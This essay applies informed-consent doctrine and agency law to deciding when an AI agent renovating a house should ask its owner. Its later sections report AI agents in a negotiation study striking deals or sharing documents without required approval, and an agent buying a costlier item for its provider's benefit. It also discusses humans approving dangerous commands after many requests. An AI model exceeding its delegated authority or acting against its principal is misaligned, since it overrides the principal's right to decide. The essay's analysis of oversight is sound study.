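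In Canterbury v. Spence, Judge Robinson limited the doctor's privilege to withhold information for the patient's good, because it could otherwise "devour the disclosure rule itself". The doctor must have sound medical reasons to expect that the information would cause a dangerous reaction, and may still have to tell a close relative. Fear that the patient will refuse treatment is not enough, since that would assume that even normal patients are unstable or perverse. There was no evidence that Canterbury's temperament made silence wise, and even if there had been, Spence could have told Canterbury's mother.

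In *Montgomery*, Kerr and Reed allowed a doctor to withhold information about a risk if disclosing it would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health", and left the exact scope of the exception for another case. They said it does not cover a doctor who stays silent to prevent a choice she considers unwise, as Dr. McLellan did about shoulder dystocia. They said that a doctor in that position should make sure the patient knows the arguments for and against each option, and then explain why she thinks one is medically preferable.

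McLellan had also decided against a further scan at 38 weeks because the earlier ones were making Montgomery anxious about the baby's size. She meant this kindly, but a later scan might have led her to offer a caesarean. People normally worry about real dangers, and if ordinary worry justified silence, doctors could withhold information about almost any serious risk.

Guidance from the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow is inconsistent about how often a doctor may withhold information because it would harm the patient. *The Montgomery Case* describes this exception as rare, but the college's slides say that the circumstances in which information harms a patient "will not be rare", though this wording may be a slip. A doctor's judgment on this is hard to check, because nobody sees how a patient would have reacted to a warning she never heard.

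### Patients who do not want to know

A patient may also waive the explanation. Kerr and Reed compare this to ignoring the leaflet that comes with a medicine, and say that a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes clear she would prefer not to discuss them. The doctor has to judge whether she really feels this way, but that takes no medical expertise.

The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow says doctors should try to find out why a patient makes such a request, check that she understands she may be unable to make a balanced decision, and record the conversation. The college also accepts that some patients would rather have the doctor decide. But a waiver does not remove the need for consent. Clinical Services Journal's *Navigating the consent minefield* reports the General Medical Council's advice that even these patients need enough information to agree to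 the treatment, which is likely to include its aim and what it will involve. The council also advises that they can change their minds at any time.

A patient's silence does not count as a waiver. Canterbury asked nothing about his operation, and the court did not infer from this that he wanted no information. A doctor who relies on a waiver has therefore already asked the patient how much she wants to hear, and she has answered.

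### Patients who cannot answer

The emergency rule covers the first hours. After that, a patient may remain unconscious for weeks, or may have dementia and never regain the ability to decide. Some people prepare for this by writing an advance directive, which records the treatments they would want or refuse. But *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write one, and that directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

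If there is no usable directive, the decision normally passes to a surrogate, usually a close relative. In many countries surrogates are supposed to exercise substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient, if able, would have decided in these circumstances, and a moral claim that this decision is the right one. If nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, the surrogate considers the patient's best interests instead.

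Surrogates often wrongly predict what a patient would want. Researchers cannot ask unconscious patients, so studies have given people hypothetical scenarios and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed these studies in 2006. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the review covered 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired responses, and more than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* gives the same figure and adds that surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than legally assigned next of kin. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not significantly improve accuracy either.

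Later work gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% across studies, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. At least one of those studies, from 1994, did find that surrogates were more accurate after discussing the patient's preferences, so it remains uncertain whether such discussions help.

Even these percentages may overstate surrogates' accuracy. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* presented four stroke scenarios to 200 pairs of patients and surrogates and found 76.5% agreement overall. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have done slightly better. Kappa, a measure on which zero means agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

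Surrogates' own wishes are part of the trouble. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed in following their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. In a study of African-American dialysis patients, which the life-story paper describes, surrogates and patients agreed on the goals of end-of-life care only 35% of the time, and the surrogates' confidence had little to do with whether they agreed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences were stable but about 30% changed unexpectedly. An error rate of around one in three is tolerable only because the patient cannot answer.

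### Predicting the patient's choice with software

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical alternative in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would choose. Critics replied that a prediction based on facts about other people, even an accurate one, would not respect the patient as an individual.

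To meet this objection, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed further training a large language model on material that the patient wrote or that describes the patient, so that it could predict the patient's preferences from that person's own values (*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, 2024). They had not completed and tested a detailed prototype by April 2026 (*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, 2026).

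Two of their critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, helped to build something similar with other machine-learning methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information on personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. It is harder to tell how well the models distinguished between individuals, because that depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation.

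Language models have had comparable results on simulated patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from real patients' answers. They showed GPT-4, now a very old model, 28 of each patient's choices between cancer treatments, and it predicted 20 further choices with 70.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten and then levelled off. Their May 2026 poster, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, reports 80.0% accuracy for 605 synthetic kidney patients when GPT-4 had seen five of each patient's earlier choices. Current models might do better, but synthetic patients are probably more consistent than real ones.

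Earp and colleagues are optimistic partly because another language model, personalised with interviews, predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to people's own consistency after two weeks. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such scores. It reanalyses an evaluation that compared how accurately AI surrogates predicted survey participants' answers with how accurately the participants reproduced their own earlier answers. The language model reached 89.0% of the participants' accuracy, while predicting the average answer to each question reached 92.6%. As with the stroke patients, a predictor can score well without using any information about the individual.

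Builders also have to decide what the software should predict. In a post on the BMJ's blog, a team planning a resuscitation predictor wondered whether to train it on the instructions in patients' records or on what patients would have wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which recorded orders matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. The records may also reflect unequal treatment. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this to cultural differences and historical mistrust. Software trained on those orders could treat mistrust of hospitals as a settled preference about dying.

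Other critics worry about privacy, damage to family relationships, and models whose answers change with the wording of a prompt. Starke and Jox argued that respecting a patient requires understanding the patient's reasons, which a language model would lack. A prediction also can't be confirmed with a patient who never recovers, and a patient who does recover may have changed. Earp and colleagues answer that human surrogates are also sensitive to wording, and that their predictions are just as hard to confirm. This is a good reply if the alternative is a relative's guess. Relatives seem open to using such predictions. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported it, though surrogates wanted to keep control of how decisions are made.

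The most promising suggestion, which Earp and colleagues credit to Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, is that the software could draft an advance directive while the patient can still correct it. Its mistakes would then matter much less, because someone would have asked the patient.

### When the doctor is sure of the answer

The grounds for not asking are alike in that asking would not help the patient. An unconscious patient cannot answer, a patient covered by the therapeutic exception would be harmed by the information, and a patient who waives the information does not want it. Routine steps fit this pattern less neatly, but a patient who holds out an arm for a needle has in a sense already answered, and probably does not want to discuss it.

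These grounds do not include already knowing what the patient would say. McLellan was certain that Montgomery would have chosen a caesarean, "as would any diabetic today". Her certainty did not excuse her for not warning Montgomery, and Kerr and Reed used it as evidence that a warning would have changed the outcome. The example is imperfect because McLellan steered Montgomery away from the choice she expected her to make. But the General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent* warns generally against relying on assumptions about what a patient might consider significant, and that warning also applies to doctors who mean to follow the patient's wishes.

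*Bennan* comes closest to an exception. Garrison thought it inconceivable that the patient would have refused the repair of a dangerous rupture at no extra risk or expense, and suggested that a patient should not be able to reject afterwards a decision he would unquestionably have approved. But the surgeon had to decide while the patient was under anaesthetic, and confidence about the patient's wishes helped to justify acting when he could not be asked. Advocates of preference predictors likewise propose them for patients who have lost the capacity to decide. However, an executor that predicted far better than any relative would make it more tempting to act without asking. Williams may have been equally confident that Mohr would want her worse ear treated, but he could have waited for her to wake up.

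## A sorting rule for an AI that carries out orders

Unlike the patient in *Mohr*, the homeowner is awake for most of the work, so her AI system can nearly always get an answer from her. It needs a way to choose which of some 400 implicit decisions to raise with her.

The consent cases supply most of the parts for such a rule. The version below is a construction from that doctrine and does not state existing law on AI:

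1. List the implicit decisions that the order leaves open.
2. Discard the options that fail on competence, because they would not work or nobody could have a reason to prefer them.
3. Refer a decision to the principal if a reasonable person in her position would attach significance to the difference between the remaining options.
4. Refer it also if the executor knows, or should know, that this principal would.
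5. Settle a decision without asking if an exception applies, such as an emergency in which nobody can reach her.
6. Put the surviving decisions to her together, with the options, their risks and a recommendation.

Everything else falls within the executor's professional discretion.

### From the order to the questions

Finding the decisions is hard. Doctors can learn the known risks of an operation from textbooks and colleagues, but the executor has no such sources for this owner's house. The executor also can't judge by how technical a decision looks, as the thread and the sperm ducts in the Minnesota case showed.

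A better method is to draw up several complete plans that would each satisfy the order, and compare what the results would be like to live with. The owner will never notice a difference in where the cables run behind the plaster. But if the pear tree survives in only one of the plans, the executor can trace that difference back to the drain, and has found a decision to refer to the owner.

Comparing whole plans also shows which decisions control others. The width of the doors, the height of the sockets, the bathroom layout and the need for a lift all depend on whether she wants to plan for stiff knees or for a wheelchair. If the executor asks about the wheelchair first, it can settle most of the other decisions itself, because the width a wheelchair needs is a technical matter. If it began with the doors, she might answer a dozen questions without learning that they all depended on the same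 choice.

The competence filter comes from *McCulloch*, where the judges let a doctor cut ten possible treatments to four. Copying their rule exactly would be a mistake, because it also lets experts discard an option based on their own view of which results are worth having. The executor should discard an option only if it would fail no matter what the owner cared about. For example, the floor may be too weak for a lift, a wiring route may be illegal, or a plan may cost £95,000. The executor can also drop an option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. The bathroom layout that spares the pear tree survives this filter even though it costs £2,000 more. Doing without something is also an option, so the owner could decide against a lift and sleep downstairs.

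The patient standard then removes most of the remaining choices. Someone in the owner's position is growing older, expects to live in the house for perhaps twenty years, and has £80,000 to spend. She has no reason to care which make of screw holds up a shelf, as long as it holds, or which way the cables run to a socket. But she would care if the best place for a lift shaft were the small room where she keeps her piano. The lift may well be worth losing the room, but the AI must leave that decision to her.

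The executor should treat risks the same way it treats rooms. Suppose one supplier offers the lift for £1,500 less than its rivals but wants an £8,000 deposit, and the executor estimates a 1% chance that the supplier will go bankrupt and keep the money. The average loss is only £80, but losing the deposit would take a tenth of her budget and might leave her without a working bathroom. A reasonable person might pay £1,500 to avoid that, so the executor should tell her about the risk. It need not mention a 1% chance of losing a £50 deposit on tiles, so, like a doctor, it cannot sort risks by probability alone.

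Under the particular-patient test, the AI must ask her about the drain, because she has mentioned that her late husband planted the tree. It might even have to ask about the screws, if she had spent years restoring the staircase with slotted brass ones. An AI may have to do more to meet this test than a doctor would. Doctors learn about their patients in short conversations, whereas an AI with access to ten years of her email could find every mention of the tree in seconds. It should search whatever she has shared for the project, but the test doesn't justify reading everything else.

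Few of the medical exceptions apply to a house. If a pipe bursts while the owner is on a long flight, the executor should shut off the water and arrange a temporary repair, leaving the choice of new pipework to her. If she has told the executor not to bother her about tiles, it should choose them. The therapeutic exception has almost no use, because news about a drain is very unlikely to make her ill. As McLellan discovered, the executor's confidence that it knows her answer is not an exception.

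The executor should put the remaining decisions to her together because they draw on the same budget. Suppose the lift costs £28,000 from a dependable supplier, a downstairs shower room £24,000, and doors, wiring and repairs £20,000. With £8,000 in reserve, that uses the whole £80,000. If the executor asked about the tree separately, she would probably agree to spend another £2,000 on it, which would put the plan over budget. If she sees everything at once, she can save the tree by accepting a smaller reserve, or pay for most of it by choosing the cheaper, less dependable lift supplier.

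For the decisions discussed so far, the rule gives these results:

| Implicit decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make of the screws | Executor | Every competent choice holds, and she will not notice the difference |
| Route of the wiring | Executor | The sockets end up in the same places |
| Stiff knees or a wheelchair | Owner | It determines much of the plan and depends on the old age she expects |
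| Width of the doors | Executor | It follows from her answer about the wheelchair |
| Lift in the piano room | Owner | She would lose a room |
| Supplier with a 1% chance of losing the £8,000 deposit | Owner | The loss could leave the work unfinished |
| Route of the drain | Owner | One route would kill a tree that she is known to value |
| Temporary repair of a burst pipe while she is on a flight | Executor | Nobody can reach her, and the repair leaves her later choices open |

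The executor should also keep a short record of what it decided alone and let her read it before work begins, in case it missed something. She may recognise, for example, that the choice about the drain is a decision about the tree.

### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theory offers another way to choose the questions. It compares the gain from learning the principal's preference with the cost of asking her:

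ask if E[max U] − max E[U] > c

Here U measures how good the result is for her, c is the burden of the question in the same units, and E is an average over the preferences she might have, weighted by how likely the executor thinks each one is. If the executor asks, it learns her preference and picks the option that suits that preference best, so she can expect E[max U]. If it does not ask, it picks the option with the best average, and she can expect max E[U]. The difference is the value of asking, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information.

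In a simple case, the right choice scores 0, a wrong one scores minus L, and the executor chooses wrongly with probability p. Asking is then worth p times L. Suppose each question takes 1 off the score. If the executor has a 20% chance of picking the wrong kitchen layout and a mistake would score minus 10 for her, asking is worth 2, so it should ask. If it has a 1% chance of being wrong about the piano room and a mistake would score minus 50, asking is worth only 0.5, so it should go ahead.

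One mistake may be more harmful than its opposite. Suppose 70% of owners like her would replace the bath with a walk-in shower. Removing a bath she wanted would be a loss of 10 to her, while keeping one she did not want would be a loss of 4, since she can still remove it later. Removing it without asking therefore has an expected loss of 3, and keeping it has an expected loss of 2.8. An executor that could not ask should keep the bath, although most owners would replace it. This one can ask, and it should, because her answer would avoid the expected loss of 2.8.

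The time she spends answering also depends on how the executor asks. Thirty minor decisions worth 0.5 each would not justify thirty separate questions. But if the executor put its proposed answers on a single page that took 5 units of her time, she could gain up to 15 by correcting it. This assumes that the decisions do not affect one another and that she reads the page carefully.

The formula often agrees with consent law. The 1% in the piano example is the chance that the executor has misjudged what she wants, not the chance that something goes wrong. The lift supplier has a 1% chance of going bankrupt, but perhaps 30% of owners would refuse to run that risk. If going ahead against her wishes meant a loss of 5 to her, asking would be worth 30% of 5, or 1.5, and the executor should ask.

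The formula and consent law give different answers when the executor is confident. Suppose she has complained about the stairs for years and seldom plays the piano, so the executor is 99% sure she would give up the room. Under the formula, it should start cutting through the floor. Consent law would probably require it to ask first, because the loss of the room is material even if she would decide as the executor expects. Under the formula, the value of asking falls towards zero as predictions improve, so a surgeon who could predict every patient's decision perfectly would never have a reason to ask permission to operate.

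Consent law protects a patient's right to decide as well as her chance of a good result, which is why Williams could commit a battery with an operation that helped his patient. However, a doctor can breach a duty under this law without owing damages. Under *Natanson*, damages for an undisclosed risk, unlike damages for treatment without permission, depend on whether asking would have led to a different choice. The formula depends on the same thing.

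One could repair the formula by adding a term for the value of making the decision oneself. If choosing the fate of her own piano room were worth 0.6 to her, the question would be worth 1.1, and the executor should ask. This is better than leaving the right out, but the executor would have to estimate how much her right to decide was worth, and would still not ask if asking were burdensome enough. A surgeon with a full schedule must ask for permission even when the patient would gain only a little from being asked.

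The repaired formula would also depend on the executor's confidence in its own predictions. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of being wrong about the piano room and the true figure is 20%, it values the question at 0.5 when the question is worth 10. Asking her is the surest way to find out whether its prediction is wrong.

It seems best to use the sorting rule as a minimum. The executor would refer every material decision, however sure it was of the answer, and use the formula to decide which minor questions to add. Courts would be unlikely to call the colour of the hallway material, but if the executor has an even chance of guessing wrong and a wrong guess would mean a loss of 3 for the owner, the question is worth 1.5. Some owners would rather leave even the piano room to a system they trust, and they can waive the question in advance.

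### Implied authority and candour

Agency law may seem a closer fit than medical law, because it governs people who carry out instructions for someone else (the principal), such as lawyers, brokers and company directors. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers an order to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months from a $100,000 investment. The order leaves open which platform to use, which customers to pursue and how to market to them. Kolt turns to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, under which an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants. Agents must sometimes seek clarification, but Kolt notes that this burdens the principal and can undermine the point of delegating. A principal may even leave an instruction vague on purpose, believing that a trained agent will judge better when the time comes.

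An agent has implied authority to fill gaps in its instructions reasonably. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The boss gets on the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do this because the task was urgent and the boss gave no other direction. In a similar example in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the boss sets a limit of $100, and an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50.

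The test is whether the agent reasonably believed that the principal had consented to the act. This is closer to the patient standard than to the Bolam test, because it concerns what the principal wants rather than what other agents usually do. But it gives the agent more discretion than consent law would. An agent might reasonably read "for my old age" as permission to install a lift, and then treat the loss of the piano room as incidental. A surgeon cannot normally reason this way, because consent to one operation does not cover another that the patient might accept.

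A duty to inform the principal leaves the agent less latitude. According to the Restatement passage that Kolt quotes, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows the principal would want, or that are material to the agent's duties. The duty extends to facts the agent should know, much like the particular-patient test, and Kolt adds that the agent has to prove that the disclosure was sufficient. An executor under this duty would have to tell the owner about the piano room, the tree and the risky supplier. But a doctor who needs consent has to wait for the answer, whereas an agent can pass on facts while the work goes ahead, so the owner may not read the message about the piano room until there is already a hole in its floor.

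Legal scholars disagree about how much of this to apply to software. Kolt thinks requiring AI agents to disclose material information is reasonable, but points out that nobody can yet reliably establish what an agent knows or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. Kolt also suggests training agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which would make them more likely to seek clarification. This would help reduce overconfidence, but it would do less to protect the principal's right to decide, because an agent that learned enough about its principal would lose its uncertainty and stop asking.

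Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly, because the incentives and penalties that influence people do not work on software. They would instead use the law to specify which harms AI agents should avoid and which goals they should meet. Their proposals include technical limits on what agents can do through other companies' systems, training agents to be loyal, and explanations that help users correct or prevent an agent's actions.

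Riedl and Desai's concern about loyalty also applies to what a principal is told. They describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The user is within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. The sorting rule would not refer this choice to the user unless the executor treated its provider's interest as a material fact, as the California court did with Dr. Golde's interest in Moore's cells.

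If the software cannot be held responsible for the duty of candour, somebody else must be. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, assigns duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour to the developer, who controls how an assistant behaves and can change it at any time. Lange applies these duties where users come to rely on an assistant over an extended period, which would probably include a renovation that lasts months. The developer seems the right party to hold responsible because the developer, unlike the owner, can inspect the threshold that determines when her system asks her something.

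An AI system may exceed its authority even when the limits are precise. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tests AI agents that negotiate for a simulated principal over things like refunds, bills and second-hand sales. The principal sets a price that the agent may accept alone and a limit it must never go beyond, and the agent has to ask about any offer in between. Someone selling a bicycle might let the agent accept $200, forbid anything under $150, and require it to ask about offers from $150 up to $200. Asking uses one of the agent's ten turns, and the principal always answers. In some scenarios the agent also needs approval to share certain documents.

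Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Depending on the model, they made an agreement or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23% of episodes. The tasks were feasible, since a simple rule-based program that Liu wrote knowing how the test worked got the right outcome without a serious breach 92% of the time. Liu kept the models' step-by-step reasoning off or low and did not test the leading closed models, which might do better. On the other hand, these agents were given their limits in writing, while an executor ordered to renovate a house has to work out for itself where the owner would want it to stop and ask.

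### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe when their models should ask. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how its Claude models should behave, says Claude should seek clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want radical changes to its content. Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what a person "really" wants. Anthropic also warns against excessive caution and says that failing to help usually has a downside.

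Ambiguity is a different test from materiality. The owner's order is fairly clear about lifts, because a lift is an obvious thing to install for someone's old age. An executor that felt sure she would accept one might see no ambiguity to clear up, and would build it for the same reason as under the formula. Another passage gives Claude a better reason to ask. Anthropic wants it to respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", which must include what happens to their piano rooms. In Anthropic's example, a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, and Claude may voice its concerns but should still try to fix the bug the user's way. That user has already made a decision, whereas the harder cases for an executor are those in which the owner does not know there is a decision to make.

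Anthropic's advice on problems discovered during a task is stricter than the rulings in some of the surgical cases. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. The court in *Kennedy* ruled that a surgeon could treat the cysts he found, but his patient was unconscious, whereas Claude can usually ask the programmer first.

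The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) deals more directly with long tasks. It requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of how far the assistant may act alone. This "scope of autonomy" covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, including money and time spent, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. OpenAI considers it impractical to confirm every step and warns that asking about trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to these rules in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, though both included unspecified minor edits.

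In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant sends one message with its understanding of the dates, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a preference for non-stop flights, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. The user can correct any of it. This is close to the last step of the sorting rule, and it shows how an executor can let a principal check an assumption without asking a separate question about it. OpenAI wants this statement of scope to resolve the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals and values, and that is also a sensible guide to what the message to the homeowner should include.

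The assistant must request approval before going beyond the agreed scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. Williams broke a rule of this kind when he operated on an ear the patient had not agreed to, for the patient's benefit. OpenAI also requires a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope.

Several of OpenAI's other rules resemble the formula. When a user's goals are unclear, an assistant that takes actions in the world should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. Before a potentially harmful action, it should ask for confirmation if the instruction seems to contain a mistake, conflicts with what the user appears to want, or may have come from somebody else. In OpenAI's example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted and unwanted newsletters cancelled. The assistant offers to archive the emails,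 so that the user can recover them, and to list the newsletters before unsubscribing from any. An executor that keeps the bath for now follows the same reasoning.

OpenAI also has a version of the reasonable person, but its effect is nearly the opposite of the one in consent law. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users generally have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", so that it can avoid unnecessary or trivial questions. This works for screws but not for the bath, because reasonable owners agree about screws and disagree about the bath. An assistant that assumed the average preference would remove a bath that three owners in ten wanted to keep. However, OpenAI treats the assumption as a default that instructions can override, and its rule on irreversible costs might still lead the assistant to ask about the bath. OpenAI's *Our approach to the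 Model Spec* likewise says that models are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, announces ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an AI agent buy things with the user's card but requires her consent first. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the seller, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. This step applies to a sweater as well as a hotel, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether a purchase is material. It works well for getting the user's permission but less well for informing her of her options. If the homeowner approved the materials for her new drain on such a screen, she would see their price and seller but nothing about the tree.

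## What people understand and approve when they are asked

The homeowner might approve her new drain without realizing that it will kill the pear tree, even though the approval screen included a warning, because the warning was the ninth line on a page about pipes. The sorting rule puts the important decisions in front of her but does nothing to make her understand them. Doctors have the same problem with consent forms, and researchers have measured how much patients understand.

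### What patients remember and understand

*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviews 14 studies, selected from 4,263 articles, that tested people's knowledge of what they had agreed to. It excludes studies that only asked whether people felt well informed. The 14 studies had between 29 and 1,835 participants each, and all concern consent to medical research, which has been tested more often than consent to ordinary treatment.

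Between 63% and 100% of participants, depending on the study, knew that they could withdraw from the research. Fewer understood randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Only 10% did in an Argentine study of rheumatology patients, though 96% did in one American group. The share who knew the risks ranged from 7% in a Malian vaccine trial to 100% in a group whose members could look up the answers in the consent form. Some of this spread arises because the questions differed and because one study tested people up to five years after they had consented.

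People also overestimate how much they have understood. In the Argentine study, 51.4% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on the test. A homeowner who ticks a box marked "I understand" may therefore believe it and be mistaken.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska expect patients in ordinary treatment to understand no more than this, and possibly less, because researchers probably explain things more thoroughly than busy doctors do. The figures Koch collects from ordinary treatment are no better. In one study, patients recalled 26.5% of the risks twenty minutes after the consent discussion, and in another the average patient recalled 18%. Among patients who had agreed to cataract surgery, 61% did not know what a cataract was and 43% wrongly believed that the surgery carried no risk.

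Most of these studies measure memory, which is only a rough guide to understanding. A patient may weigh a risk sensibly when deciding and be unable to name it a few days later. But some lapses are too large to dismiss as ordinary forgetting. *Patient and Proxy Recall After Providing Written or Oral Informed Consent* describes a trial in Geneva whose patients had a median age of 83. Staff spent an average of 24 minutes presenting the study to each patient, or to a relative if the patient could not decide. Thirty days later, 32% of those who had consented did not know that they or their relative were taking part.

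Other people remember the facts but do not see what follows from them. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly, but only about 35% of them correctly answered the one question that required an inference. Watching a video instead of reading a form made no difference. A single question is weak evidence, but it suggests that an executor should state consequences as well as facts. The owner may read that the drain will pass two metres from the pear tree and not realise that the digging will kill it, so the executor should tell her that the tree will die.

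Understanding is sometimes better than this. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, a randomised trial, 86.4% of 884 participants scored at least 5 out of 7 for comprehension, and those who only read the text did as well as those who also watched a video. The trial tested only people who had agreed to take part, but it shows that a large group can understand a plain electronic form.

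Part of the problem is that doctors often explain very little. *Trust in the Balance* (Perry, Cox and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 3,552 decisions made during 1,057 recorded visits to doctors. According to Koch, only 9% of the decisions met the researchers' criteria for informed decision-making. Better forms help a little. One trial in *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* found that patients recalled an average of 1.43 risks after signing a form written for their operation, and 0.67 after signing a general one. Conversation seems to help more, particularly when the doctor asks the patient to explain the operation back and then corrects any mistakes the patient makes.

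### Koch's case for testing comprehension

The patient standard governs what a doctor discloses, and courts applying it do not ask whether the patient understood. Koch argues that this encourages doctors to disclose too much, because a long list of risks protects them in court even if it confuses the patient. The judges in *McCulloch* also worried about overloading patients with information, but they responded by letting doctors shorten the list of treatments.

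Koch would keep the duty to disclose and also require that this particular patient understood the risks, benefits and alternatives. The doctor would have to check her understanding when she decides and record the result, because her memory after an injury is unreliable. A patient who did not want to know could waive the check in advance.

Koch's aim is hard to dispute, since a patient who does not know what a cataract is can hardly evaluate cataract surgery. But a doctor controls only what she says, and under Koch's rule she could explain an operation well and still be in breach because the patient misunderstood. Gopal Sreenivasan, whom Koch cites, accepts that disclosure aims at comprehension but denies that consent is valid only when the patient understands. Koch also concedes that there is no agreed way to measure understanding. A cautious surgeon using a poor test might refuse to operate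 on a patient who wanted the surgery but kept failing the test.

These objections have less force against an AI system, which has no other patients waiting and can keep an exact record of the conversation. It could ask the owner what she expects to see from her kitchen window next spring, and if she mentioned the pear tree, her answer would show that she had misunderstood the plan. The system could then explain the drain again in a different way instead of refusing to work for her. But a conversation like this would take her several minutes, and she could not have one about every decision.

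### Ten thousand questions

A renovation may involve 400 implicit decisions, and an executor that built a hospital or ran a company's software would face many more. If it referred 10,000 decisions to its principal and she spent 30 seconds on each, she would need about 83 hours, or two full working weeks. A question like the one about the drain would need more than 30 seconds.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence of how people respond to repeated requests for permission. Claude Code is a programming tool that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and it can ask for permission before each action. Users approved 97% of these single requests but rejected 39% of the plans the tool showed them for approval.

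Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so an approval rate of 97% does not prove that users were careless. Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

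Anthropic published these numbers to argue for showing users fewer requests, so it had a reason to present human approval unfavorably. The testers also had nothing at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. People may be more careful with their own files, though at work they also have deadlines. The decline during a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, since the setting didn't change. But fatigue may not explain all of the decline, because testers who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner.

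If attention does wear out in this way, the earlier formula for the value of asking is too generous. It assumed that the owner's answer would reveal what she wanted. Let *a* be the chance that she notices what is at stake and gives the answer she would give on reflection. If a careless answer simply approves what the executor was going to do anyway, the executor gains from asking only when

a × p × L > c

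In the piano room example, with a 20% chance of error and a loss of 50, the question was worth 10. If the owner were only as alert as the testers at the start of a session, it would be worth 1.7. At their level after 50 requests, it would be worth 0.5, which is less than the cost of asking, 1. An owner would surely notice a question about her piano more often than a tester notices a bad command, so these figures only illustrate that a question is worth less when the person answering is less alert.

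Besides taking half a minute, a trivial question makes her less likely to notice the next important one. An executor should therefore ask fewer minor questions than the simple formula suggests, and should ask about the piano room before the hallway paint.

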